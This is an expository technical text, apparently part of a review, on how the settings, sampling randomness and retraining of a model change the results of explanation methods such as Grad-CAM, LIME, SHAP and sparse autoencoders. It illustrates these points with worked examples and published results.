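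**The averaging** in step 3 has a more basic problem, according to Draelos and Carin (2020). In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, they argue that it can highlight places the model did not use. Suppose the last convolutional layer has one feature map with two cells, left and right, each with the value 2. One fully connected layer multiplies the left cell by 2 and the right cell by 0, so the score is 4 and comes entirely from the left cell. The gradients are 2 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 1 and multiplies each cell by that average, so both cells get a 2. If the right cell's weight were −1, the average would be 0.5 and both cells would get a 1, even though the right cell lowered the score.

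Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

In the example this gives 4 and 0. When a network ends in one fully connected layer and the user picks the last convolutional layer, the gradients are the weights of the fully connected layer. The network then adds up the products, plus a constant, to get the score, so Draelos and Carin can prove that HiResCAM highlights only cells that raised the score. The proof covers cells of the feature map. Each cell draws on a wide area of the image, so the model may not have used the exact pixels under the highlight.

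The guarantee doesn't cover layers before the last convolutional layer, or networks with several fully connected layers, such as the VGG network on which Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM. Many common networks, including standard ResNets and DenseNets, average each feature map into one number before a single fully connected layer. The gradient is then the same at every cell of a feature map, so averaging it changes nothing and the two methods give identical explanations at the last convolutional layer. The objection therefore applies to fewer networks than the paper's title suggests.

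To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging layer. Using photographs of 20 kinds of object, they measured how far each map was from the locations the model used. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every kind, which follows from the proof and is no extra evidence for it. Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. But Grad-CAM matched hand-drawn outlines of the objects slightly better on average, with an overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet, and crowd workers usually judged its highlights to be larger and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin reply that overlap is the wrong measure of an explanation, since a model may recognise a train by its tracks. They are right, so a Grad-CAM map that looks more sensible may be less accurate.

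**The enlargement** adds no information, but it can change what a reader sees. Suppose that a 2 by 2 heatmap has a 1 in its top left cell and 0 elsewhere, and the software enlarges it to 4 by 4. Nearest-neighbour upsampling copies each cell into a block of four pixels, so four pixels get a 1. Bilinear upsampling, which Selvaraju and colleagues used, blends neighbouring cells according to distance. If the software lines up the two grids by their outer edges (half-pixel alignment), the top left cell has a weight of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 in the four columns and the same in the four rows. Each pixel's value is the product of the two:

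| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selvaraju and colleagues marked pixels above 15% of the maximum when they drew boxes around objects. At that threshold, nearest-neighbour marks four pixels and bilinear marks eight, so the highlighted area doubles with the same model and scores. Some software lines up the centres of the corner pixels instead, which changes the weights to 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Both alignments mark eight pixels at 15%, but at 20% corner alignment still marks eight and half-pixel alignment marks six. On a real VGG map, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of the image, so the smooth edge of a highlight comes from interpolation and doesn't show where an object ends.

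### LIME and SHAP: what counts as near, and what counts as absent

LIME weights each sample by its distance from the input, and the kernel width σ sets how near a sample must be to count. In the earlier example of min(x, 1) at x = 2, if the kernel is so narrow that only samples at 1, 2 and 3 matter, the outputs are all 1, so the fitted line is flat and the input gets a coefficient of 0. If the kernel is wide enough to give equal weight to samples at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the outputs are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the coefficient is 0.2. Each line is the best linear fit to its samples. There is no natural size for a "local" region, and Sarpong and Commey treat the choice as a modelling assumption.

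For images, the user also chooses a segmentation, which divides the picture into the patches that can receive scores. Suppose the three features of f = x₁·x₂ + 0.6·x₃ are patches, and features 1 and 2 are the two halves of a dog's face. If LIME weights all eight combinations of patches equally, it gives each half 0.5, and feature 3 ranks first with 0.6. If the segmentation joins the halves into one patch, the face gets 1 and ranks first. Shapley values change in the same way. Each segmentation scores a different set of patches, so finer patches are not better in the way that more samples are. The fill colour for removed patches is also a definitional setting, for the same reason a baseline is.

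The choice of background data changes the quantity that SHAP computes. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its background average. Suppose a model takes off 2 points for every $1,000 of debt, and an applicant owes $20,000. If the background is all applicants, who owe $15,000 on average, the SHAP value of her debt is −10. If it is only approved applicants, who owe $8,000 on average, the value is −24. If it is only refused applicants, who owe $26,000 on average, the value is +12, and the explanation counts her debt in her favour. All three values are exact and differ only because the background differs. An applicant who wants to know why she was refused probably cares most about the comparison with approved applicants, but the lender has to choose that comparison because the software can't infer it.

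Background data involves both kinds of setting. The population to draw from is a definitional setting, and the number of rows to draw is a numerical one. The section on randomness covered the sampling error from drawing too few rows.

The rule for filling in absent features also changes what SHAP computes, and TreeSHAP and the sampling versions usually use different rules. Suppose that a model uses only income, and that income and years of schooling rise in perfect step in the data. If SHAP fills in each absent feature independently of the others, schooling scores 0. If it uses only values consistent with the features present, schooling provides the same information as income, so the two share the credit equally. Sarpong and Commey report that some researchers prefer independent filling because the other rule confuses association with cause, while others object that independent filling evaluates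 the model on people who could not exist. The two rules agree when the features are independent of one another, but real applicants' features rarely are. Independent filling seems the better choice for explaining what the model does with its inputs, since crediting a feature the model doesn't use would mislead anyone trying to debug it.

### Choices inside a plain gradient

The choices that the "None" for vanilla gradients in the *Saliency Cards* table leaves out can each change what the map means.

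One such setting is **which output to differentiate**. Suppose a classifier has two classes, greyhound and wolf, and brightening a certain pixel raises both raw scores by the same amount. The gradient of the raw greyhound score with respect to that pixel is positive, but the gradient of the greyhound probability is zero, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. The first gradient measures evidence for a greyhound, and the second measures evidence for a greyhound rather than a wolf. Selvaraju and colleagues used the raw score for Grad-CAM, while Sundararajan and colleagues explained the softmax probability in their photograph examples.

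Another setting is **whether to keep the sign**. Sundararajan and colleagues plotted Integrated Gradients for a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, with positive scores in green and negative ones in red. The edges of the lesions were positive and their interiors negative, which suggests that the network attends to the boundary. A map of absolute values would have shown both parts as important. The sign matters even more with SmoothGrad. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half of the noisy copies and −1 in the other half, the signed values average to 0 and the absolute values average to 1.

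The remaining choice is **how to combine the colour channels**. Suppose one pixel has gradients of 0.6, −0.5 and 0 on red, green and blue, and another has 0.3 on all three. Simonyan and colleagues' rule keeps the largest magnitude, which gives 0.6 and 0.3, so the first pixel looks twice as important. Adding the signed values gives 0.1 and 0.9, so the second looks nine times as important. For Integrated Gradients, adding has the advantage that the pixel scores still sum to the change in output.

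### What a report has to state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, and present it as a suggestion rather than an agreed standard. Four of the items concern a method's mathematical properties, the tests it has passed and its known weaknesses. The other six concern what someone else would need in order to get the same scores. Spelled out to the level of the examples above, they come to this:

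- the exact model, the input and any resizing or rescaling of the input
- the output explained, including the class and whether it is a raw score or a probability
- what counts as a feature, with the segmentation for image patches
- the baseline, background rows or fill value, and the rule for filling in absent features
- the method's other definitional settings, such as the path, layer, kernel width, noise level or mask size
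- the number of steps or samples, where on each step the software takes the gradient, the random seed, the software version and an estimate of the remaining error
- every operation between the scores and the picture: sign, colour channels, upsampling and its alignment, rescaling, clipping and threshold

Even careful reports can omit details. Sarpong and Commey fill in their checklist for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 with the raw score of the predicted class, a baseline blurred by 30 pixels, a straight path and 200 steps, which is enough to reproduce the scores. But under features and display they write only that the attribution is at pixel level, so two people could follow the report and draw different maps. Their other example explains a credit model with TreeSHAP and 1,000 reference rows from the training data, and reports no sampling error. That is true only for those rows, so the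 report should also identify them or, if they were drawn at random, give the seed.

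## What happens when the same explanation is run again

A complete report lets someone else rerun the explanation on the same model and input with the same settings. If the method samples, the scores will differ a little between runs. How much that matters depends on what people do with the scores. A lender that gives each refused applicant three main reasons needs to know whether another run would have given the same three.

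### Measuring the difference between two runs

Suppose one run assigns scores of 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06 to an applicant's five features. The table compares this run with three possible second runs.

| Second run | Scores | Vector distance | Top-three distance | Kendall's τ | Rank-biased distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 3 and 4 swap | 0.10, 0.09, 0.07, 0.08, 0.06 | 0.014 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
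| Ranks 1 and 2 swap | 0.09, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Top score doubles | 0.20, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

- **Vector distance** is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the scores.
- **Top-three distance** is one minus the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both top-three lists divided by the number on either. When ranks 3 and 4 swap, the lists share two features out of four, so the distance is 1 − 2/4. Only four values are possible: 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, for zero, one, two or three replaced features.
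- **Kendall's τ** is a rank correlation. It is the number of feature pairs that both runs put in the same order, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. Swapping two neighbours reverses one pair of the ten, which gives (9 − 1)/10.
- **Rank-biased distance** comes from comparing the top feature, then the top two, then the top three and so on, with more weight on the earlier comparisons. A swap at the top therefore costs more than a swap further down.

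The run with the largest vector distance is the only one that leaves the ranking unchanged.

LIME chooses a few features and then estimates their coefficients, and both steps can vary between runs. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed two indices, each running from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures how consistently LIME chooses the same features. If three calls return {debt, income, job}, {debt, income, age} and {debt, income, job}, the three pairs of calls share 2, 3 and 2 features out of 3, so the VSI is the average of 67, 100 and 67, or 78.

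The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the coefficients from repeated calls. For each feature, the software puts a 95% confidence interval around the coefficient from every call and finds the percentage of pairs of intervals that overlap. If the intervals for debt are −0.22 to −0.16, −0.20 to −0.14 and −0.12 to −0.06, one of the three pairs overlaps, so debt scores 33. The CSI is the average score over all features.

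The CSI is a lenient test, because the 95% intervals of two independent estimates of the same coefficient overlap more than 99% of the time if their errors are equal and correctly calculated. This is true whether LIME used 50 samples or 50,000. A low CSI means that the coefficients vary by more than their calculated errors, but imprecise coefficients can still have a high CSI.

Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a model trained on loan applications from several Italian financial institutions. They called LIME ten times under each of two settings to explain the model's prediction for one good payer. With a suitable kernel width and regression penalty, both indices were high, and the main features (the credit bureau score and recent missed instalments) made financial sense. With badly chosen values, each call gave a different explanation. Calculating the indices took 10 to 12 seconds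 on a laptop, so there is little reason to rely on a single call.

The VSI can also be used to compare methods. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) ran LIME and Kernel SHAP ten times each on models that predict the outcome of a process, such as a hospital case, from the events so far. They used 22 data sets and reduced each ranking to the smallest group of top events that determined the prediction. For a neural network, LIME's VSI ranged from 28 to 96, and Kernel SHAP's from 23 to 100 on the ten data sets where it did not run out of memory. LIME did worst on the data set with the longest cases, and Kernel SHAP did worst on data sets with more than 300 types of event. Yaacov and colleagues were promoting their own method, which scored at least 70 on every data set with that network. It adds only 100 random samples to a fixed set of training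 examples, so some of its stability comes from drawing fewer random samples.

### Five runs of SHAP on the same person

Hwang and colleagues ran a more thorough experiment on four tables of data. German Credit and Give Me Some Credit concern loans, ACS Income is US census data on who earns more than $50,000, and Diabetes is medical data. On each they trained five types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, a small neural network, and FT-Transformer, a larger neural network designed for tables.

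They separated two sources of variation. In one set of runs, they kept the trained model and changed the seed that picks the 100 background rows. In the other, they kept the explainer's seed and retrained the model with a different seed. Each set had five runs, which gave ten pairs to compare for each person.

Differences were judged against reference levels built from random explanations. For vector distance, a total score of 0.4 was split at random among the features, with most of it going to the top third, and the typical distance between two such splits was calculated. This was repeated with different amounts of randomness, and the lowest result became the threshold. For ten features, the formula gives about 0.125. That is a high threshold, because a feature's score could fall from 0.10 to 0 between two runs without reaching it.

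For rankings, the threshold was the average top-three distance between two random shuffles of a shared order, again at the mildest setting. The shuffling made a ranking less likely the more pairs it put out of order. On German Credit, the threshold was 0.298. The smallest top-three distance above zero is 0.5, so any change in the top three features exceeds the threshold.

When only the background rows changed, vector distance exceeded its threshold in 0% of comparisons after rounding, for every data set and model. The top three features of FT-Transformer's explanations changed much more often:

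| Data set | Features | People explained | Pairs of runs with different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 8 | 9,192 | 24% |
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 49% |

These percentages are easier to interpret without the reference level. None of the rates in the table exceeds the roughly 57% of pairs in which two random rankings have different top threes at the mildest setting of the shuffling model. But the reference rankings are meant to be noisy, and a lender would hardly be satisfied with reasons only somewhat steadier than shuffled ones. On Give Me Some Credit, about half of the comparisons would have given an applicant a different list.

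Even the leading feature on that data set differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs, compared with 4.4% on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes. For 67.7% of the 9,000 people, the five runs did not all give the same leading feature, which a swap between third and fourth place could not explain. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the scores on this data set are often so close that small changes reorder them, as in the first two rows of the earlier example, but they did not measure the gaps between scores for individual people.

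The 28% for German Credit includes two kinds of sampling error, because Kernel SHAP also sampled feature subsets on that data set and the experiment's seeds did not control that sampling. On the other three data sets, only the background rows varied, so the 42.9% comes from the choice of 100 background rows.

A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. Explanations generally varied more when the model's probability was between 40% and 60%, but on Give Me Some Credit some models had less stable rankings for people whose probability was above 90% or below 10%. One German Credit applicant had a 94% predicted chance of being a bad risk. No two runs gave this applicant the same top three features, and no feature made the top three in more than three of the five runs. The number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This case is extreme, since the median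 applicant had three features that appeared in at least four of the five top threes.

With hundreds of features, the lists often changed between runs. On a heart-rhythm data set with 278 features, the top three features differed in 78% to 84% of pairs of runs, and the top feature differed in 34% to 38%.

### How variation falls with more samples

Using more background rows reduced the disagreement between runs, although by less than the square-root rule might suggest. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of FT-Transformer comparisons with different top threes fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. Sixteen times as many rows should cut the sampling error to about a quarter, but features with close scores keep swapping places until the error is well below the gap between them. On Diabetes, using the entire training set removed the random choice of rows, and the disagreement rounded to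 zero. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of top threes for the neural networks still differed with the entire training set, because Kernel SHAP continued to sample subsets of features.

Computing explanations for 9,000 people with 100 rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 10 seconds per person. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, 1,600 rows would take two to three minutes per person, which is practical for one disputed loan but not for every applicant.

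Müller, Toborek and colleagues tested smaller sample budgets in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023). They ran each method ten times on every input at each budget and averaged the vector distances between runs across up to 100 neural networks per data set. The table gives results for Dry Bean, which has 16 features, and Ionosphere, which has 34.

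| Samples | SmoothGrad, Ionosphere | LIME, Dry Bean | Kernel SHAP, Dry Bean | Kernel SHAP, Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.030 | 0.156 | 0.609 | about 102,000 |
| 50 | 0.021 | 0.096 | 0.294 | about 1,800 |
| 75 | 0.017 | 0.072 | 0.223 | 0.199 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.187 | 0.156 |
| 125 | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.165 | 0.133 |

The methods' scores have different scales, so the columns show how quickly each method stabilizes as samples are added, but not which method is most stable. Five times as many samples should divide the error by √5, or about 2.24. SmoothGrad's distance on Ionosphere fell by almost exactly that factor. LIME's fell by a factor of 3.0 on Dry Bean and Kernel SHAP's by 3.7, because a regression with barely more samples than features is much less reliable than the square-root rule implies.

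The enormous distances for Kernel SHAP probably have the same cause. With 34 features and 25 samples, the regression has no unique solution, and with 50 samples it can still be close to having none. On news texts averaging 43 words, the distances stayed in the thousands or millions up to 100 samples and dropped to 1.7 at 150. Captum, the software Müller and colleagues used, defaulted to 25 samples for Kernel SHAP and 50 for LIME. They concluded that these defaults are too small for many models and that users should check the number of samples for each model, because even networks that differed only in their starting weights needed different numbers.

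### How many places in a ranking are reliable

Repeated runs can also show where a ranking stops being meaningful. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explanation 50 times and drew a curve of each feature's score distribution. They then measured the separation between curves, from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves that do not overlap. An explanation is "k-stable" if the curves of its top k features are all at least 0.9 apart.

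For two normal curves with the same standard deviation, a distance of 0.9 requires the average scores to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Suppose three features average 0.60, 0.40 and 0.35, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The top two are clearly separate because their averages are 4 standard deviations apart. The lower two are only 1 standard deviation apart, which gives a distance of 0.55. The explanation is 2-stable, and a careful report would present the lower two as tied.

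The experiment compared LIME, SHAP and DiCE on 50 cases from each of four tabular data sets, with random scores as a check. DiCE looks for altered inputs that get a different prediction. On a random forest, SHAP separated at least as many top features as LIME in every case on two data sets, and in 74% and 96% of cases on the other two. LIME generally did better than DiCE. On a data set about customers leaving a company, random scores matched or beat DiCE in 96% of cases, although many of these may have been ties at a low k.

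SHAP's scores barely changed between runs on two data sets, which seems to contradict the experiment on loan applicants. The background rows probably explain the difference. Conti and colleagues used the same background data for LIME and SHAP, whereas Hwang and colleagues drew new rows for every run. Once the background is fixed and SHAP has enough samples to cover the feature subsets, little randomness remains. Researchers who call SHAP stable therefore need to state whether the background changed.

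Sometimes a group of features is reliable even when the order within it is not. For LIME on the customer data, the top four features were clearly separated from the rest in about 30% of cases, and the top six in about 60%. A user who only needs a shortlist could report the top six without ranking them.

### Retraining the model

Rerunning an explanation on a retrained model is a different experiment, because the model has changed. In the SHAP experiment, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background rows did on German Credit and Diabetes, which have fewer than 1,000 rows each. Redrawing the background rows generally had the larger effect on the two data sets with about 45,000 rows. There were exceptions among the five classes of model. Hwang and colleagues attribute the pattern to models varying more when training data is scarce.

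Müller and colleagues removed every source of randomness from training except the starting weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. These networks gave nearly identical output probabilities, but their explanations differed widely under most methods. The measured difference depended heavily on whether the researchers compared the explanation vectors or the top features.

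Two networks can reach the same prediction through different features, so their explanations can differ and both be right. This can happen even with a deterministic explanation method, since a different network has a different gradient. A lender that retrains its model every month could therefore make the same decisions as before but give different reasons for them. It also can't reuse stored explanations from the old model.

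### Explanations of language-model internals

The same problem occurs when researchers explain what happens inside language models. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long list, which researchers then try to label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features had a close match in the other run, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret, so a single run misses real patterns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features,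 Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions. The others matter little individually, but groups of them describe the same underlying structure in different ways.

Some methods look for circuits, the small sets of connections inside a model that produce a given behaviour. Attribution patching, a fast way to find them, uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if an internal activation took its value from an altered input. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each data set and also varied the settings. The circuits they found often had quite different connections. Part of the variation remained when they calculated the effects exactly on GPT-2 small, because a connection's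 effect differs from one input to the next. Resampling the data is closer to changing the background data in SHAP than to repeating an identical run.

### Stable explanations that are wrong

Rerunning an explanation shows how much it varies with sampling, but doesn't reveal errors that are the same in every run. Replacing SHAP's random background rows with K-Means cluster averages makes it more repeatable. Hwang and colleagues compared the K-Means explanations with a reference that used all the training rows and the same number of feature subsets. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the K-Means explanations had a different top three features from the reference. With 100 random rows, only 6% did, even though random rows gave more variation from run to run. Across all five models, the K-Means top three differed from the reference in 78% to 90% of comparisons. The decision tree's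 result is the clearest, because some of the neural networks returned slightly different outputs in the reference runs, so the background may not explain all of the difference for those models.

Averaging the background data with K-Means can introduce an error that repeating the run will not reveal. Suppose a cluster contains 95 borrowers with no late payments and 5 with one. The average is 0.05, which the software rounds to the nearest observed value, 0. If the model splits on whether a borrower has ever paid late, the background no longer reflects the 5 late payers, and this happens in every run that forms this cluster. The K-Means scores are correct for the compressed population but wrong for a user who wanted a comparison with the actual borrowers.

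Conti and colleagues point out that a method that always returned the same arbitrary, distinct scores would get the highest possible k-stability without reflecting the model at all. Visani and colleagues likewise warn that ten LIME calls can agree with one another and still be far from the model. *OptiLIME* (2020), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, therefore looks for the most stable explanation among those that still fit the model well enough, as measured by R², the share of variation that the fitted line accounts for. R² is computed only on the artificial points that LIME generated, so a good fit can still come from combinations of income and debt that no real applicant has.

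## What happens when the settings are changed

Researchers find out how much an explanation depends on a setting by changing that setting, keeping everything else the same and comparing the results. The *Saliency Cards* table lists the settings, and these comparisons show how much they matter.

### An early sweep of seven methods

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran the first large sweep of this kind. They tested vanilla gradients, gradient × input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches step by step for the smallest area that removes the classifier's confidence when blurred.

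The experiments explained the decisions of two standard image classifiers of the time, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a "robust" version of each. Developers make a classifier robust by repeatedly altering the training images slightly, in whatever way most increases its error, and training it to give the right answer anyway. The explanations for all four classifiers covered the same 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and all four had classified every photograph correctly.

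Bansal and colleagues compared maps with a structural similarity score, which is 1 when two maps are identical. They also put every map through three tests:

- **Localization error** measures how badly the map locates the main object in the photograph.
- **Insertion** starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in order, from the highest-scored to the lowest. A good map brings the model's confidence back quickly, so a high score is better.
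- **Deletion** blanks out the pixels of the original image in the same order. A good map makes the confidence collapse quickly, so a low score is better.

The table shows their results for the two versions of ResNet-50. The spread is the standard deviation of each photograph's localization error across the settings tried, averaged over all photographs.

| What changed | Similarity, ordinary | Similarity, robust | Spread, ordinary | Spread, robust |
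|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 50 to 800 noisy copies | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Occlusion: patch of 52, 53 or 54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Occlusion: patch of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| LIME: random seed | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Making the occlusion patch one pixel wider or narrower barely changed the heatmap, but it moved the localization error by about 0.12 on ResNet-50 and 0.09 on GoogLeNet. That is about a quarter of the mean errors Bansal and colleagues report (0.46 and 0.35), though they describe it as about 10%. Localization may be more sensitive than the heatmap because it counts only pixels above a brightness cutoff, so a tiny change near the cutoff can shift the whole outline.

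Larger changes in patch size can make the map useless. Bansal and colleagues put a tennis ball on a black 224-by-224-pixel image. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map, because the classifier still recognised the ball with part of it covered. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. The right patch size depends on the size of the object, which the user may not know in advance.

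Smilkov and colleagues inspected their SmoothGrad maps by eye and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. The maps in this sweep also looked stable, but their average similarity to the 50-copy map was only 0.79 on ResNet-50 and 0.64 on GoogLeNet. The difference matters little to someone who wants to know roughly which regions influenced the prediction, but a lot to someone who needs values for individual pixels.

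### Why dataset averages hid the problem

Papers that introduce explanation methods usually report a score averaged over a data set. Bansal and colleagues point out that these averages can look stable even when the explanations of individual images change greatly.

For a single photograph, changing LIME's seed moved the insertion score by about 0.04. Some photographs scored higher with the new seed and others lower, so most of the movement cancelled out in the average. If the errors are independent across photographs, averaging over 1,735 of them divides the spread by √1,735, or about 42, which leaves roughly 0.001. A researcher who saw only the average would conclude that the seed didn't matter.

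Changing LIME's number of superpixels moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. The same cancellation affects this ratio, because superpixel count can push many photographs' scores in the same direction, and such shifts survive averaging. On the estimate above, the seed moves the average by about 0.001, so the superpixel count moves it by about 0.13. That is only about three times the 0.04 that the seed causes in a single photograph. This calculation is rough, and an individual photograph can react more strongly than the average does, but the 130.5 ratio does not mean that the seed can be ignored when explaining one photograph.

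These ratios also depend on the range of values tested. For Meaningful Perturbation, changing the number of search steps shifted the average insertion score 74 times as much as changing the seed, and changing the blur radius shifted it 16.6 times as much. A narrower range of steps would have given a smaller ratio.

### What robust classifiers changed

Explanations of the robust classifiers generally depended less on the settings than explanations of the ordinary ones. Across the four settings tested (SmoothGrad's sample size, the patch size and the two seeds) and the three tests, the scores varied 2.4 times less on average for the robust classifiers. Meaningful Perturbation's maps settled after about 10 steps on the robust ResNet-50, compared with the default of 300, but kept fluctuating on the ordinary network.

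This is probably because training a classifier to ignore small pixel changes also smooths its gradients. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to a photograph, the robust classifiers' gradient maps changed far less than those of the ordinary ones. Robust training helps methods that rely on gradients, but it did not consistently help occlusion or LIME, which cover whole patches, a change the training did not include. With patches of 5 to 53 pixels, the robust ResNet-50's maps were less alike than the ordinary one's.

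Robust classifiers are also less accurate. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.6% to 56.3%, and GoogLeNet's from 68.9% to 50.9%. A stable explanation of the robust model does not explain the ordinary one, so switching to a robust model only helps users willing to deploy the less accurate model.

Bansal and colleagues also found that methods that clean up a noisy gradient can make the explanations of two different models look alike. As they increased the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad, the maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient maps of a robust one, which was trained to ignore small changes in the image. Integrated Gradients showed the same trend when they averaged it over more trials, each with its own baseline image. They warn that users may wrongly conclude that the two models work in the same way. But SmoothGrad estimates the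 gradient of a smoothed model, so its maps should somewhat resemble those of a robust network. Users would be mistaken to read them as explanations of the original network.

### Grad-CAM: layers and upsampling

Grad-CAM usually takes its map from the last convolutional layer. *Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the maps from all the convolutional layers. It enlarges the maps to a common size and weights each layer by its average gradient. It then caps the largest weights (winsorization) and adds up the weighted maps. If four layers have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 10, a cap of 3 makes the last layer count only as much as the third. The user sets the cap as a percentile of the positive weights. A low percentile gives early layers more influence and brings out fine detail, while a high one emphasises the broad regions of the late layers.

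Wall and colleagues trained four networks on 933 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection with hand-drawn outlines of objects, and tested them on 928 others. They used an automatic threshold to turn each heatmap into a highlighted area and measured how much it overlapped the outlined object. Overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. The table gives the average overlap for correctly classified photographs.

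| Network | Upsampling | Last layer only | Plain average of all layers | Winsor-CAM, best percentile per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Bilinear | 0.390 | 0.428 | 0.469 |
| DenseNet121 | Nearest-neighbour | 0.379 | 0.417 | 0.456 |
| InceptionV3 | Bilinear | 0.374 | 0.370 | 0.405 |
| InceptionV3 | Nearest-neighbour | 0.369 | 0.360 | 0.399 |
| VGG16 | Bilinear | 0.274 | 0.272 | 0.301 |
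| VGG16 | Nearest-neighbour | 0.265 | 0.262 | 0.290 |

(The fourth network, ResNet50, is left out because Wall and colleagues give two different values, 0.347 and 0.354, for the same last-layer result.)

Winsor-CAM has the highest overlap in every row, but the comparison favours it because Wall and colleagues tried eleven percentiles for each photograph and kept the one whose map best matched the hand-drawn outline. Someone explaining a new photograph has no such outline. Wall and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the percentile this way gives an upper bound on performance and simulates an expert who always picks the best value.

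On DenseNet121, the last layer alone scored 0.390 and the plain average of all layers scored 0.428. Winsor-CAM scored between 0.441 and 0.445 at every fixed percentile from 0 to 100, and 0.469 with the best percentile for each photograph. About half of the total gain came from averaging the layers, and about 0.024 came from choosing each photograph's percentile with the correct answer already known. As in Bansal and colleagues' sweep, the percentile seems not to matter on average, but the best value varies between photographs.

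Using nearest-neighbour instead of bilinear upsampling lowered the last-layer overlap scores by only 0.005 to 0.011. Winsor-CAM's overlap fell slightly more in all three networks, by 0.006 to 0.013. The change affects a map's appearance much more, because each cell of a 7 by 7 map becomes a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Wall and colleagues expect upsampling to affect multi-layer maps less, since the finer early layers smooth out the coarse late ones. The overlap scores don't support this, but it may be true of how the maps look.

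With Winsor-CAM, the user doesn't choose a layer but has to choose a percentile and whether a layer's weight is the average or the maximum over its feature maps. With bilinear upsampling, the average did better on DenseNet121 (0.469 against 0.453) and the maximum did better on VGG16 (0.331 against 0.301), so neither is a safe default.

Čižmárová, Dostálová and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligent Method Grad-CAM in Medical Images Processing*, compared layers of a ResNet50 that they had trained to sort brain scans into four stages of dementia. They built a web tool that switches between layers on the same scan. They thought the last layer generally worked best, but in a few scans its map highlighted the background, and an earlier layer's map sometimes highlighted an area inside the brain instead. Because they judged the layers by eye, their comparison shows that the choice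 of layer can move a highlight, but not which map is right.

### Segmentation: LIME on scanned documents

LIME's default superpixels suit photographs better than scanned pages, where the meaningful units are blocks of text. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested how much this matters on invoices, budgets and forms from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. They compared two standard superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with plain grids and with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the text. The model was a ResNet-50, and LIME hid patches by blacking them out.

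Consistency in the table is the average rank correlation between repeated runs, and R² again measures how well LIME's linear model fits its samples.

| Segmentation | Consistency | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
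| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
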